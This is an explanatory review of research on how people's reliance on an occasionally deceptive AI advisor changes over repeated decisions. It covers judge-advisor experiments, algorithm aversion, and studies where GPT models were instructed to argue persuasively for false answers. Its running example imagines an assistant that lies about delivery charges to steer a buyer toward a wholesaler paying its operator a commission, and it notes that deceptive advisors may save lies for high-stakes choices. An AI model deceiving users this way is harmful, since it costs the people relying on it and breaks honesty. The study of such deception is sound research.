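# How trust in an occasionally deceptive AI advisor changes over repeated decisions

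## What is an occasionally deceptive advisor, and how is reliance on it measured?

An occasionally deceptive advisor is an AI system or person that usually gives honest advice but sometimes gives false advice to mislead whoever makes the final decision. Psychologists have long studied how people use advice from one another, but research on advice from AI is newer. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reviewed this research across disciplines alongside research on advice from humans. Researchers have not settled how people's use of an occasionally deceptive advisor changes as they consult it repeatedly.

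Many people already consult AI about money. In a spring 2026 Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults, about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI, according to Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help, But Few Trust It* (2026). Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 British retail investors, 54% of whom had used AI for information about investments.

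Suppose a restaurant's produce buyer asks an AI assistant every morning which of two wholesalers will fill the day's order for less. On nine mornings in ten, the assistant compares the prices and names the cheaper one. On the tenth, it names the more expensive one, because that wholesaler pays a commission to the company that runs the assistant, and it supports the recommendation with a false claim about delivery charges. The buyer pays the invoice and never sees what the other wholesaler would have charged. This example is invented, but *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, warns of a similar problem, in which outside instructions make AI assistants covertly advertise particular goods.

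The assistant's *deception rate*, the share of its recommendations that are deceptive, is 10%. Its *track record* is its whole history of true and false advice to her, and she has seen only part of it. To see the rest, she would need *outcome feedback*, which means being shown the correct answer after she decides. The *discovery probability* is the chance that she ever learns that a given piece of deceptive advice was false, perhaps because a friend who buys from the other wholesaler mentions his prices.

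### Deception and error, trust and reliance

*Deceptive advice* is a false recommendation or explanation that the advisor gives in order to mislead, or that someone has instructed it to argue for. If nobody aimed to mislead, the false advice is an *error*. Including instructions in the definition lets experimenters study deceptive advice without settling the disputed question of whether an AI system has aims of its own, because they can tell the system which false answer to defend.

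On any one morning, the buyer cannot tell an honest error from deceptive advice. Over a hundred mornings, the two may follow different patterns. Errors tend to occur when the task is hard, so she could learn to double-check unusual orders. Deceptive advice is most common when somebody benefits from it, and it comes with reasons that hide the fault (deceptive explanations can persuade people even more than honest ones). What people learn from an advisor's errors may therefore do little to protect them from its lies.

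Valerio Capraro and his coauthors studied how people respond to errors from an AI model that nobody had told to mislead them. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes their experiments, which had not yet passed peer review. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, choosing questions that the model almost always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the model. Those with access also admitted ignorance less often, declining to answer 6% of the questions in the first experiment, compared with 36% for people without AI.

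An experiment by Greubel and colleagues tested deception in the strict sense. Participants chose between two providers of an investment, one of which was always cheaper overall, though not obviously. Some chose alone. Others had help from a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers controlled whether that help was correct or biased. Better choices earned participants more money. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), AI can support decisions substantially, but only when its advice is correct. Each participant made only one decision, so they had no track record to learn from.

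Few experiments have varied how often an AI deceives the same person, so much of what follows about repeated decisions relies on related studies of errors, of advisors that are always wrong or wrong half the time, and of human liars.

*Trust* is what a person believes or reports about an advisor's dependability. *Reliance* is how often or how far the person's decisions follow the advice. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, a review of how people handle inaccurate chatbot answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance, and they criticise researchers for often conflating the three. The buyer may suspect the assistant is wrong but place the order anyway because there is no time to phone the other wholesaler.

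People can also trust an advisor more than they rely on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people made a donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or with no advice. They judged the AI advisors more rational, convincing and trustworthy than the human ones, but their donations did not differ between the conditions. Similarly, in the Gallup poll, about eight in ten adults had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but only about a third of those who sought advice went to one. Reliance depends on many things besides trust, including cost, which probably explains part of the gap in the poll.

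### The judge-advisor experiment

Because the trust people report can differ from how they behave, researchers usually measure reliance through behaviour. The standard design is the judge-advisor experiment. The person making the decision, called the "judge", first answers unaided, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. In a repeated version, the judge does this for dozens of rounds, with or without feedback on the outcome after each one.

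Researchers need the judge's first answer to distinguish reliance on the advice from agreement with it. If the buyer already favours the wholesaler that the assistant names, her order matches the advice but was not influenced by it. With two options, researchers therefore look at the rounds where the first answer and the advice disagree. The *switch rate* is the share of those rounds in which the judge changes to the advised option. If the buyer disagrees with the assistant on 30 mornings and switches on 21 of them, her switch rate is 70%.

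For answers on a scale, such as a sum to invest, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who plans to invest 40 dollars, hears a recommendation of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of a possible 40, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because there is no distance to move. An average weight can also hide whether a judge is choosing which advice to take. A judge who moves halfway every time averages 0.5, but so does a selective judge who adopts every second recommendation and ignores the rest.

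Researchers can also ask judges to bet money on their final answers. The bet shows how much confidence the advice has produced, and the stakes discourage careless agreement. In three of their experiments, Capraro and his coauthors paid for correct answers, fined wrong ones and gave nothing for declining. IBM reports that people grew more cautious but the AI still had an effect. Trust ratings are easy to collect after every round, and they may register a change of mind that has not yet affected behaviour. For the reasons above, they cannot replace measures of behaviour.

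### Why less reliance is not the same as protection

Every one of these measures can go down while the person becomes no safer. Let the buyer make 100 decisions between two wholesalers, with 90 honest recommendations and 10 deceptive ones. "Following" here just means that her final choice matches the advice. She is right when she follows honest advice and right when she rejects deceptive advice. If she follows a share *h* of the honest recommendations and a share *d* of the deceptive ones, then

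right decisions = 90*h* + 10(1 − *d*)

The difference *h* − *d* is her *discrimination*: how much more often she follows honest advice than deceptive advice.

| The buyer follows | Recommendations followed | Discrimination | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100 | 0 points | 90 |
| 90% of both kinds | 90 | 0 points | 82 |
| 60% of both kinds, after a scare | 60 | 0 points | 58 |
| 90% of honest, 30% of deceptive | 84 | 60 points | 88 |

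After the scare, she avoids four of the ten deceptions instead of one, but she also rejects 27 more honest recommendations, so she makes 24 fewer right decisions. A trust rating or an overall count of followed advice would correctly show that she became warier, but not that her wariness made her decisions worse overall. The buyer in the last row follows nearly as much advice as she did before the scare and does far better.

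Even the discriminating buyer makes two fewer correct choices than a buyer who follows every recommendation. When 10% of recommendations are deceptive, selective rejection produces more correct choices only if the buyer is more than nine times as likely to reject a deceptive recommendation as an honest one. She is only seven times as likely (70% against 10%). Blind reliance on a mostly honest advisor is therefore hard to beat on the number of correct choices. But that measure gives every morning equal weight, and a deceptive advisor has good reason to save its lies for big orders. If a wrong choice on a deceptive morning loses ten times as much as one on an honest morning, blind reliance loses 100 units. The discriminating buyer loses 39 units, 9 from the honest recommendations she rejected and 30 from the three deceptive ones she followed.

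Discrimination can also mislead, because a person can score well on it while ignoring the advisor. A buyer who is right 70% of the time alone and never listens to the assistant will match 70% of its honest recommendations and 30% of its deceptive ones, which gives a discrimination of 40 points. To show that a person has learned something about the advisor, a researcher needs the person's first answers and needs to see discrimination grow over the rounds by more than skill at the task would explain.

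Rare deception makes that difficult to observe. The same buyer's first choice would differ from about 27 of the 90 honest recommendations and 7 of the 10 deceptive ones. Her switch rate on deceptive advice is then based on only seven mornings, so one different decision changes it by 14 percentage points. An experimenter needs very many rounds or participants, which may be one reason so few have tried.

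Some evidence suggests that people are poor at matching their reliance to the quality of advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers, some better than the participant and some worse, some overconfident and some cautious. Participants improved with advice but took too little account of who was giving it, partly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. Telling good advisers from bad ones, as they had to, is easier than the buyer's task of telling good advice from bad when both come from the same assistant in the same tone.

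### The investment experiments

Some of this difficulty would disappear if distrust alone made people resist advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists in London, tested whether it does in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. As Antipov recounts, they first asked participants whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most said a human. Participants then studied some investments and made a first decision. Next, they received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor and could change how much they invested. Their own winnings and losses depended on the result.

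In all three experiments, people moved about as far towards AI advice as towards human advice. In one experiment, which also looked at trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human advisor but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes think that people dislike AI for reasons that have little bearing on how they judge a particular piece of advice. Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* relays their analogy with learning styles, in which someone may prefer to watch a video but still learn more from a text.

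An earlier conference poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), reported two experiments of this design, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43 per round, so people typically moved a bit less than halfway toward the advice. Participants slightly preferred human advisors, averaging 56.78 in the smaller experiment on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The results suggest that the mild distrust of AI most participants felt made no detectable difference to how far they moved, although people with strong preferences did follow advice more from the kind of advisor they preferred.

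Other researchers have found that the source of advice does matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people favoured human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), customers were more likely to adjust their investments to match the advice if a human banker had the final say over it than if it came from the AI alone. These customers were making real investment decisions, so the result may carry more weight than one from a laboratory game. It is therefore unclear whether AI influences people as much as humans do.

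These experiments compare sources of advice. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the recommendations were good, so their results cannot show whether participants followed good advice more than bad advice. An average over 26 or 32 rounds also cannot show whether participants relied on the advisor more at the end than at the start.

With experience, the buyer may learn to resist deception. By the hundredth morning, she would still follow honest recommendations about as often as she did in the first week, but follow deceptive ones much less. Alternatively, her reliance may stay high because deception is rare. The assistant is right nine mornings in ten, and if the discovery probability is one in five, she can expect to learn of two lies in a hundred mornings.

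## How does reliance change after people see an AI make mistakes?

If the produce buyer finds out that the assistant has sent her to the more expensive wholesaler, she will probably rely on it less for a while. Almost all the evidence for this comes from experiments on errors by statistical models and AI systems that nobody had set up to mislead. Since she cannot tell at first whether the assistant made an error or lied, these experiments are a fair guide to her first reaction, but a weaker one to what she does once she suspects a motive.

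### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested it in five studies with 2,367 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read the files of real former students, including test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. Another group made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results. A third group saw both sets of predictions, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose in advance whether the model's predictions or their own would count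 for all ten of a new set of students. They would earn a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true rank.

People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The other three studies that varied what participants saw found the same result. Two of those asked people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was the better forecaster throughout, with human errors 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model outperform the human. In three of four comparisons, even these participants chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

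Seeing the human forecaster make errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain this, because the result held in the last study, where people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. The effect of seeing the model perform was not always large. In the biggest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

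Part of the drop in confidence corrected an overestimate. In the first study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how often they thought each forecaster's predictions landed within five percentiles of the truth. Potential earnings indicate the real rates. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 by staking all ten predictions on the model and $1.38 by staking them on themselves.

| Forecaster | Control group's estimate | Estimate after seeing both forecasters | Actual rate |
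|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People who had no experience of the model thought it was far better than it was. Those who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts gave lower estimates, though still about twice the true rate. Their estimates put the model 5 points ahead of the human, close to its real lead of 4. Even so, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. People who were equally confident in both also tended to choose the human, so people had to think the model was clearly better before they would bet on it. Seeing a few errors could therefore lead people to choose the human without persuading them that the model was worse.

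These studies are less informative about repeated decisions because participants made one choice that covered every later prediction. They could not follow the model on some students and overrule it on others. The experiments also ended there, so participants who had rejected the model had no chance to return to it.

### Algorithm appreciation

People do not necessarily start out averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21)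 and predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academics were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected people to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the three experiments above, participants revised their estimates without learning how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst's control groups had not seen the model's results either, and Logg and colleagues point out that these groups chose the model more often than the human. On this reading, people can start out trusting an AI advisor more than a human one and stop doing so once they see its errors.

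That reading has exceptions. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who regularly make forecasts. The meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association also suggests the opposite. Visible errors do not always end the preference. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer's advice over a human's after seeing the computer err.

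### The betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game of 60 questions to track reliance over repeated decisions, continuing to measure it after the AI made errors.

For each question, participants saw an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI had been right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up, and the displayed confidence was the main clue.

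The AI was simulated and programmed to be right 70% of the time, with a displayed confidence of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. The best strategy was to accept every answer with confidence above 45% and reject the rest, which would give a correct judgement about 91% of the time. People in the control group, who saw 60 questions of this kind, learned to do almost as well, judging 89% correctly.

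A second group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with a displayed confidence of 70–100%, then 45 normal questions. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and they judged 78% of the answers correctly. After the five errors, they bet 1.4 cents less than they had before. Another group saw five right answers with a confidence of 10–40% instead, and their bets fell less. On the questions that followed, both groups earned less than the control group, which made 5.2 cents per question. People who had seen right answers with low confidence earned 4.2 cents, and those who had seen confident errors earned 4.0.

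Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants bet on their own judgement of each answer, including judgements that the AI was wrong. A smaller bet therefore means that a participant felt less able to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The buyer has a similar problem, because she also needs to know which recommendations to reject.

A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

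| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
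| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine lowered them no further. Earnings, however, kept falling as errors increased. From the 19th question onwards, people who had seen no confident errors won 207 cents on average, compared with 158 after five errors and 118 after nine.

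People recovered their judgement faster than their willingness to bet. After question 40, those who had seen five errors judged 90% of answers correctly, nearly as many as the control group, but still bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. Because wins and losses were equal in size, betting the full 10 cents maximised expected winnings on any judgement more likely to be right than wrong. Multiplying the average bet by the difference between the shares of correct and incorrect judgements gives a rough estimate of winnings per question, which is 5.7 cents for the control group and 4.2 for the five-error group. If the five-error group had bet as much as the control group with no better judgement, it would have won 5.4 cents. Smaller bets therefore explain about four-fifths of its shortfall after question 40.

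An average session lasted 6.7 minutes, so the slow recovery was measured over only about five minutes, the time people took to answer the 45 normal questions after the errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might soften people's feelings about the AI, and the game cannot show whether the buyer would still be cautious a month later.

The errors also came in a row, which makes a malfunction easy to notice. At a deception rate of 10%, honest recommendations would usually separate the lies. The result for a single error is therefore more relevant to the buyer than the result for five, although it is also the least certain. On the other hand, the planted answers were more like deceptive advice than ordinary errors are, because the researchers deliberately made them false and gave them misleadingly high confidence.

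### When feedback raises reliance

People who see an AI's errors usually see its successes too, and the overall effect can be positive. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, two of them for practice. They then saw the same couples again with predictions from an AI system that was about 79% accurate in tests, and could revise their estimates. Some participants learned the outcome after each couple, while others never did. Some also saw charts explaining the AI's predictions.

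Feedback raised the weight of advice, a measure of reliance, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had no reliable effect. Although feedback increased reliance in both experiments, it clearly improved the accuracy of people's final predictions in only one.

One reason may be that feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. Without feedback, participants moved past the AI's prediction (a weight above 1) in 8.5% of cases and moved away from it (a weight below 0) in 3.2%. With feedback, these shares rose to 21.3% and 6.6%. People's errors were largest when they moved far past the AI's prediction or away from it.

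In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues looked at how the result for one couple affected the next decision. Sometimes a participant's first estimate was better than the AI's, but the participant moved towards the AI's estimate and did worse. After this happened, participants who received feedback relied less on the AI for the next couple.

Ahn and colleagues also conclude that feedback increases trust over time, but their evidence for a gradual rise is less direct. When people with feedback moved further towards the AI on one couple, they also moved further on the next. That could mean their reliance carried over from one decision to the next without rising steadily.

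Bad luck may also explain some of the lost reliance. If an AI gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of a second date and three decline, its forecasts were exactly right, but a participant who followed its advice on one of those three couples would still see a failure.

Feedback may have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments because people compare an AI's performance with what they expected. Dietvorst's participants expected the model to be within five percentiles nearly half the time, but it was that accurate less than a fifth of the time. If this explanation is right, people should rely more on an AI after seeing it do better than they expected. However, in an airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how the model had performed relative to expectations, and the answers of people who had watched it averaged near the middle of the scale. This counts against the explanation.

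The form of the decision may also affect how much reliance changes. Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model for all later predictions at once, so a small loss of confidence could reverse their choice, whereas Ahn's participants could express the same loss by moving slightly less towards the advice.

### How often evidence changes people's stated beliefs

People often see an AI succeed or fail without changing how accurate they say it will be. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI, ten each about grammar, travel plans and images. For each decision, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their belief that the AI would be correct in future from 0 to 100. This rating stayed the same in 67.3% of cases and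 changed by less than five points in 76.4%.

The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian rule, which calculates how far a given record of successes and failures should move a belief:

new belief = (*S* × starting belief + correct answers) / (*S* + correct answers + wrong answers)

Here *S* is the strength of the starting belief, measured in past observations. Suppose the buyer starts out 90% sure of the assistant, with *S* = 10 mornings. If she discovers a lie, her belief falls to 9/11, or about 82%. Nine mornings of honest advice bring it back to 90%.

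On average, participants' ratings moved about half as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would match it). Among the ratings that moved, the slope was 0.95, so the average mixes many cases of no change with a smaller number of nearly full adjustments. Because the second slope includes only ratings that changed, it does not show that people's underlying judgments follow the rule. Biswas and colleagues also point out that a rating may stay the same despite a small change of mind, or because the participant habitually uses round numbers or is bored with the question.

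Surprising results were more likely to change a rating, and failures changed ratings slightly more often than equally surprising successes. Revising ratings seems to have made them more accurate. People who changed at least one rating started an average of 30.5 points from the AI's true accuracy and were 21.1 points away by the end of a task, while those who never changed a rating stayed 29.5 points away.

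It is unclear how closely people's use of the AI follows these ratings. Participants changed their ratings after 30% of the decisions in which they used the AI and 33% of those in which they did not. This shows only that using the AI made little difference to whether they changed a rating. Biswas and colleagues did not model beliefs and later choices together, and they say ratings might change while reliance does not.

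### Early and late errors

The Bayesian rule also shows why the timing of an error could matter. If the buyer discovers a lie on the first morning, her belief drops 8 points, from 90% to 82%. If she sees 90 honest mornings first, her belief rises to 99%, and a lie then lowers it by only about 1 point. After 90 honest recommendations and one lie, the rule gives 98% whether the lie came first or last, but an early lie leaves her belief lower on the mornings in between.

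Real people may give early experience even more weight than this. Ahn and colleagues cite research in which first impressions of an AI's performance strongly affected how people saw it over several sessions. In Biswas and colleagues' data, people changed their ratings after 36–37% of the first three decisions in each task, and after about 29–33% of later ones. Early evidence counting for more could explain this pattern, but so could fatigue or the particular order of successes and failures. Dhuliawala's game cannot show whether early experience counts for more, because the errors always began at the 11th question. A direct test would vary when the errors occur, keep their number the same, and compare people's reliance at the end.

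### Which advice people stop following

Participants in these experiments lost trust in response to errors they could see. Dhuliawala's game revealed the truth after every bet, and Dietvorst's participants saw the correct result beside each prediction. Ahn's experiments show how much this feedback matters. Some participants never received it, and their reliance on the AI for the next couple did not detectably fall after following it had made their estimates worse. The buyer also gets no feedback on most mornings. Whether she could become suspicious in another way, such as from the assistant's arguments, is a separate question.

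When people do see an error, they often become warier of unrelated advice. In Ahn's experiments, each couple was a new case, but after the AI misled people about one couple, their errors grew on the next.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this spillover by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and planting confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other. People lost more trust in the subject with the errors, but more than half of the drop carried over to the other subject, where the AI was as reliable as before. Some carry-over is reasonable, because faults in one area can indicate faults elsewhere. If the buyer reacts in the same way to a false claim about delivery charges, she will be most suspicious of what the assistant next says about delivery, but she will also believe it less about prices.

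## Can people learn that an AI advisor misleads them without being shown the right answers?

The produce buyer can check the assistant's arguments against what she knows about the market, even on mornings when she never learns which wholesaler was cheaper. If the assistant claims that a wholesaler charges for delivery and she remembers it being free, she may start to doubt its other claims. Over time, she could learn from such clues how far to rely on it.

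People in some earlier experiments seem to have learned how accurate an advisor was without being shown the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found very little of this ability in people talking to AI advisors instructed to mislead them. The advisors lied every time, half the time, or only in the last conversation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about deliberate deception, but weaker evidence about an assistant that lies one time in ten.

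### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

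Participants then discussed five of these questions with an advisor in a text chat. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question, told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible, and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and that the study involved some deception. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one in the first experiment. After each conversation, participants answered the question again.

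The advisor built its track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer all four times in some groups, twice in others, and never in others. These conversations covered questions that the participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two wrongly. In every group, the advisor agreed with two of the participant's first answers and disagreed with the other two. It disagreed with the two wrong answers if it was always right, and with the two correct ones if it was always wrong.

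In the fifth conversation, which tested the effect of the record, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer. The share of participants who ended up agreeing with the advisor is therefore the share who switched answers, or the switch rate.

### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. They were unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%. On that question, they switched to the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between 95% and 61% was significant (p = 0.005), but the 80% rate did not differ significantly from either.

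People this unsure sometimes change their answer for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues estimated that this alone would produce a switch rate of about 40%. Participants still followed the worst advisor more often than that, even though they had just seen it argue for four wrong answers in a row.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who received no feedback. The switch rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. After four conversations, people were no less willing to follow an advisor that always lied than one that never lied.

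These two experiments took place at different times, and participants were easy to persuade on the final question because they were unsure of it. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not, and by ending with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The advisor always argued for the false answer, and only about 3% of participants would be expected to switch by chance.

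| Advisor's record before the last conversation | Unsure participants, feedback | Unsure participants, no feedback | Confident and correct participants, feedback | Confident and correct participants, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the advisor's record again made a large difference. Without feedback, participants switched somewhat more often for the advisor that had always lied, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

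The switch rates may be unusually high. In similar studies, people's confidence typically shifts by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the advisors here often shifted it by 40 or more. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and probably had no emotional attachment to topics such as the smoothness of billiard balls. The students in the first three experiments also came from a single American university. These problems affect the comparison between people with and without feedback less, because both groups answered the same questions without incentives.

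About half the participants in Experiment 3 saw only a single line naming an answer, with no argument or conversation. These hints were less persuasive than conversations, with an overall switch rate of 17% compared with 42%, but the advisor's record had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% of participants switched after a run of correct hints and 6% after a run of wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

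Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn how useful the advisor is as a signal, as they might learn whether a barometer predicts rain. In their view, a good conversation then adds persuasion without necessarily building a special bond. They had expected the advisor's record to matter more in conversations than for hints, but on their main measure it did not detectably matter more. It did on a secondary measure, the change in confidence, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

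### The first lie after a run of honest advice

The advisor that told the truth four times and then lied is the closest these experiments come to occasional deception. In Experiment 1, its lie succeeded in 96% of cases, but this was in only 24 conversations, all with people who were unsure of their answers. In Experiment 3, among people who had received feedback, the lie also persuaded 67% to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain about.

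Without feedback, the same lie persuaded 38%. Feedback on honest advice therefore seems to have made people more vulnerable to the first lie. The registered analyses tested this only indirectly, by checking whether feedback widened the gap in switch rates between the always-right and always-wrong advisors, which it clearly did (p < 0.001). With feedback, the switch rate was 27 points lower for the always-wrong advisor and 29 points higher for the always-right one. The 29-point difference is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about 10 points by a rough calculation that assumes the smallest groups the published totals allow. The corresponding difference in the first two experiments was only 5 points, but the rate there was already 90% without feedback and could hardly rise.

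The way the researchers chose the questions suggests why feedback had this effect. Participants with the always-right advisor learned that each time it contradicted them, it was right and they were wrong about something they felt sure of. Deferring to it the third time was reasonable given the evidence they had. Self-doubt alone cannot explain the result, because participants with the always-wrong advisor also learned that two of their confident answers were wrong, yet they became less willing to follow it.

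Suppose the buyer phones the other wholesaler every day after placing her order. If the assistant always lied, she would know within a week. But it lies one morning in ten, so nine of her ten calls will confirm its advice, and those calls may make her more likely to follow it on the tenth morning than if she had never called. The tenth call would expose the lie, but only after she had acted on it.

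These experiments didn't test how much that discovery would change her behaviour. They ended with the lie, so nobody had to decide whether to follow the advisor again after catching it once. They also couldn't test a low deception rate with only five short conversations in one sitting. In the conversations that made up its record, the advisor never lied, lied half the time or always lied.

### Where trust starts

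Participants relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation. In Experiment 4, those who disagreed with it in that conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the advisor as it proved itself.

Participants then relied less on the advisor if feedback showed it had been wrong. In Experiment 1, when the half-right advisor disagreed with them, participants switched answers 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. For the always-wrong advisor, the switch rate fell from 56% to 35%. The half-right advisor's rate started higher because it told the truth more often. The rate for the always-right advisor rose from 80% to 95%.

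The evidence that honest advice builds reliance is weaker. In a registered test in Experiment 4, an AI advisor with a perfect record succeeded 83% of the time in the first conversation and 90% in the last, which was not a significant increase. The comparison was imperfect because the advisor usually argued for true answers in the first conversation but for false ones half the time in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the success rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). The rise was not significant when they used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the advisor was arguing for a true answer (p = 0.098).

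Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisors starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits Dietvorst's finding that the control group overestimated a model it had never seen perform. The 29-point difference in Experiment 3 fits less well, because honest advice with feedback seems to have increased trust considerably. Perhaps people's initial trust is enough to sway them when they are unsure or wrong, but they need feedback confirming that the advisor has been right before they will abandon a correct answer they are nearly certain of. No experiment has tested this explanation.

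The buyer may therefore rely heavily on the assistant from the first week, before it has earned her trust. A company could exploit her without first giving her a long run of honest advice, although such a run might help it get away with larger lies.

### AI advisors and human advisors

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisors with human ones. They recruited adults online and assigned some to play the advisor, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The AI advisor was now GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone received feedback, and the last question was one the participant had been confident about, whether or not they were right.

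A good record helped AI advisors far more than it helped human advisors. AI advisors persuaded participants in 90% of the last conversations if they had always been right and 55% if they had been right half the time. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. About half of the 63 participants whose AI advisor had a perfect record heard it argue for a false answer in the last conversation. Only about six of the 63 were not persuaded, so even if all six were resisting a lie, roughly four lies in five succeeded.

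Other judge-advisor experiments have found that people rely more on human advisors who have been accurate, so this one does not show that people generally ignore human advisors' track records. Its human advisors had to defend answers that they often did not understand. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When an advisor defends a right answer with a bad argument, the listener has little reason to expect good advice next time, even after feedback confirms the answer.

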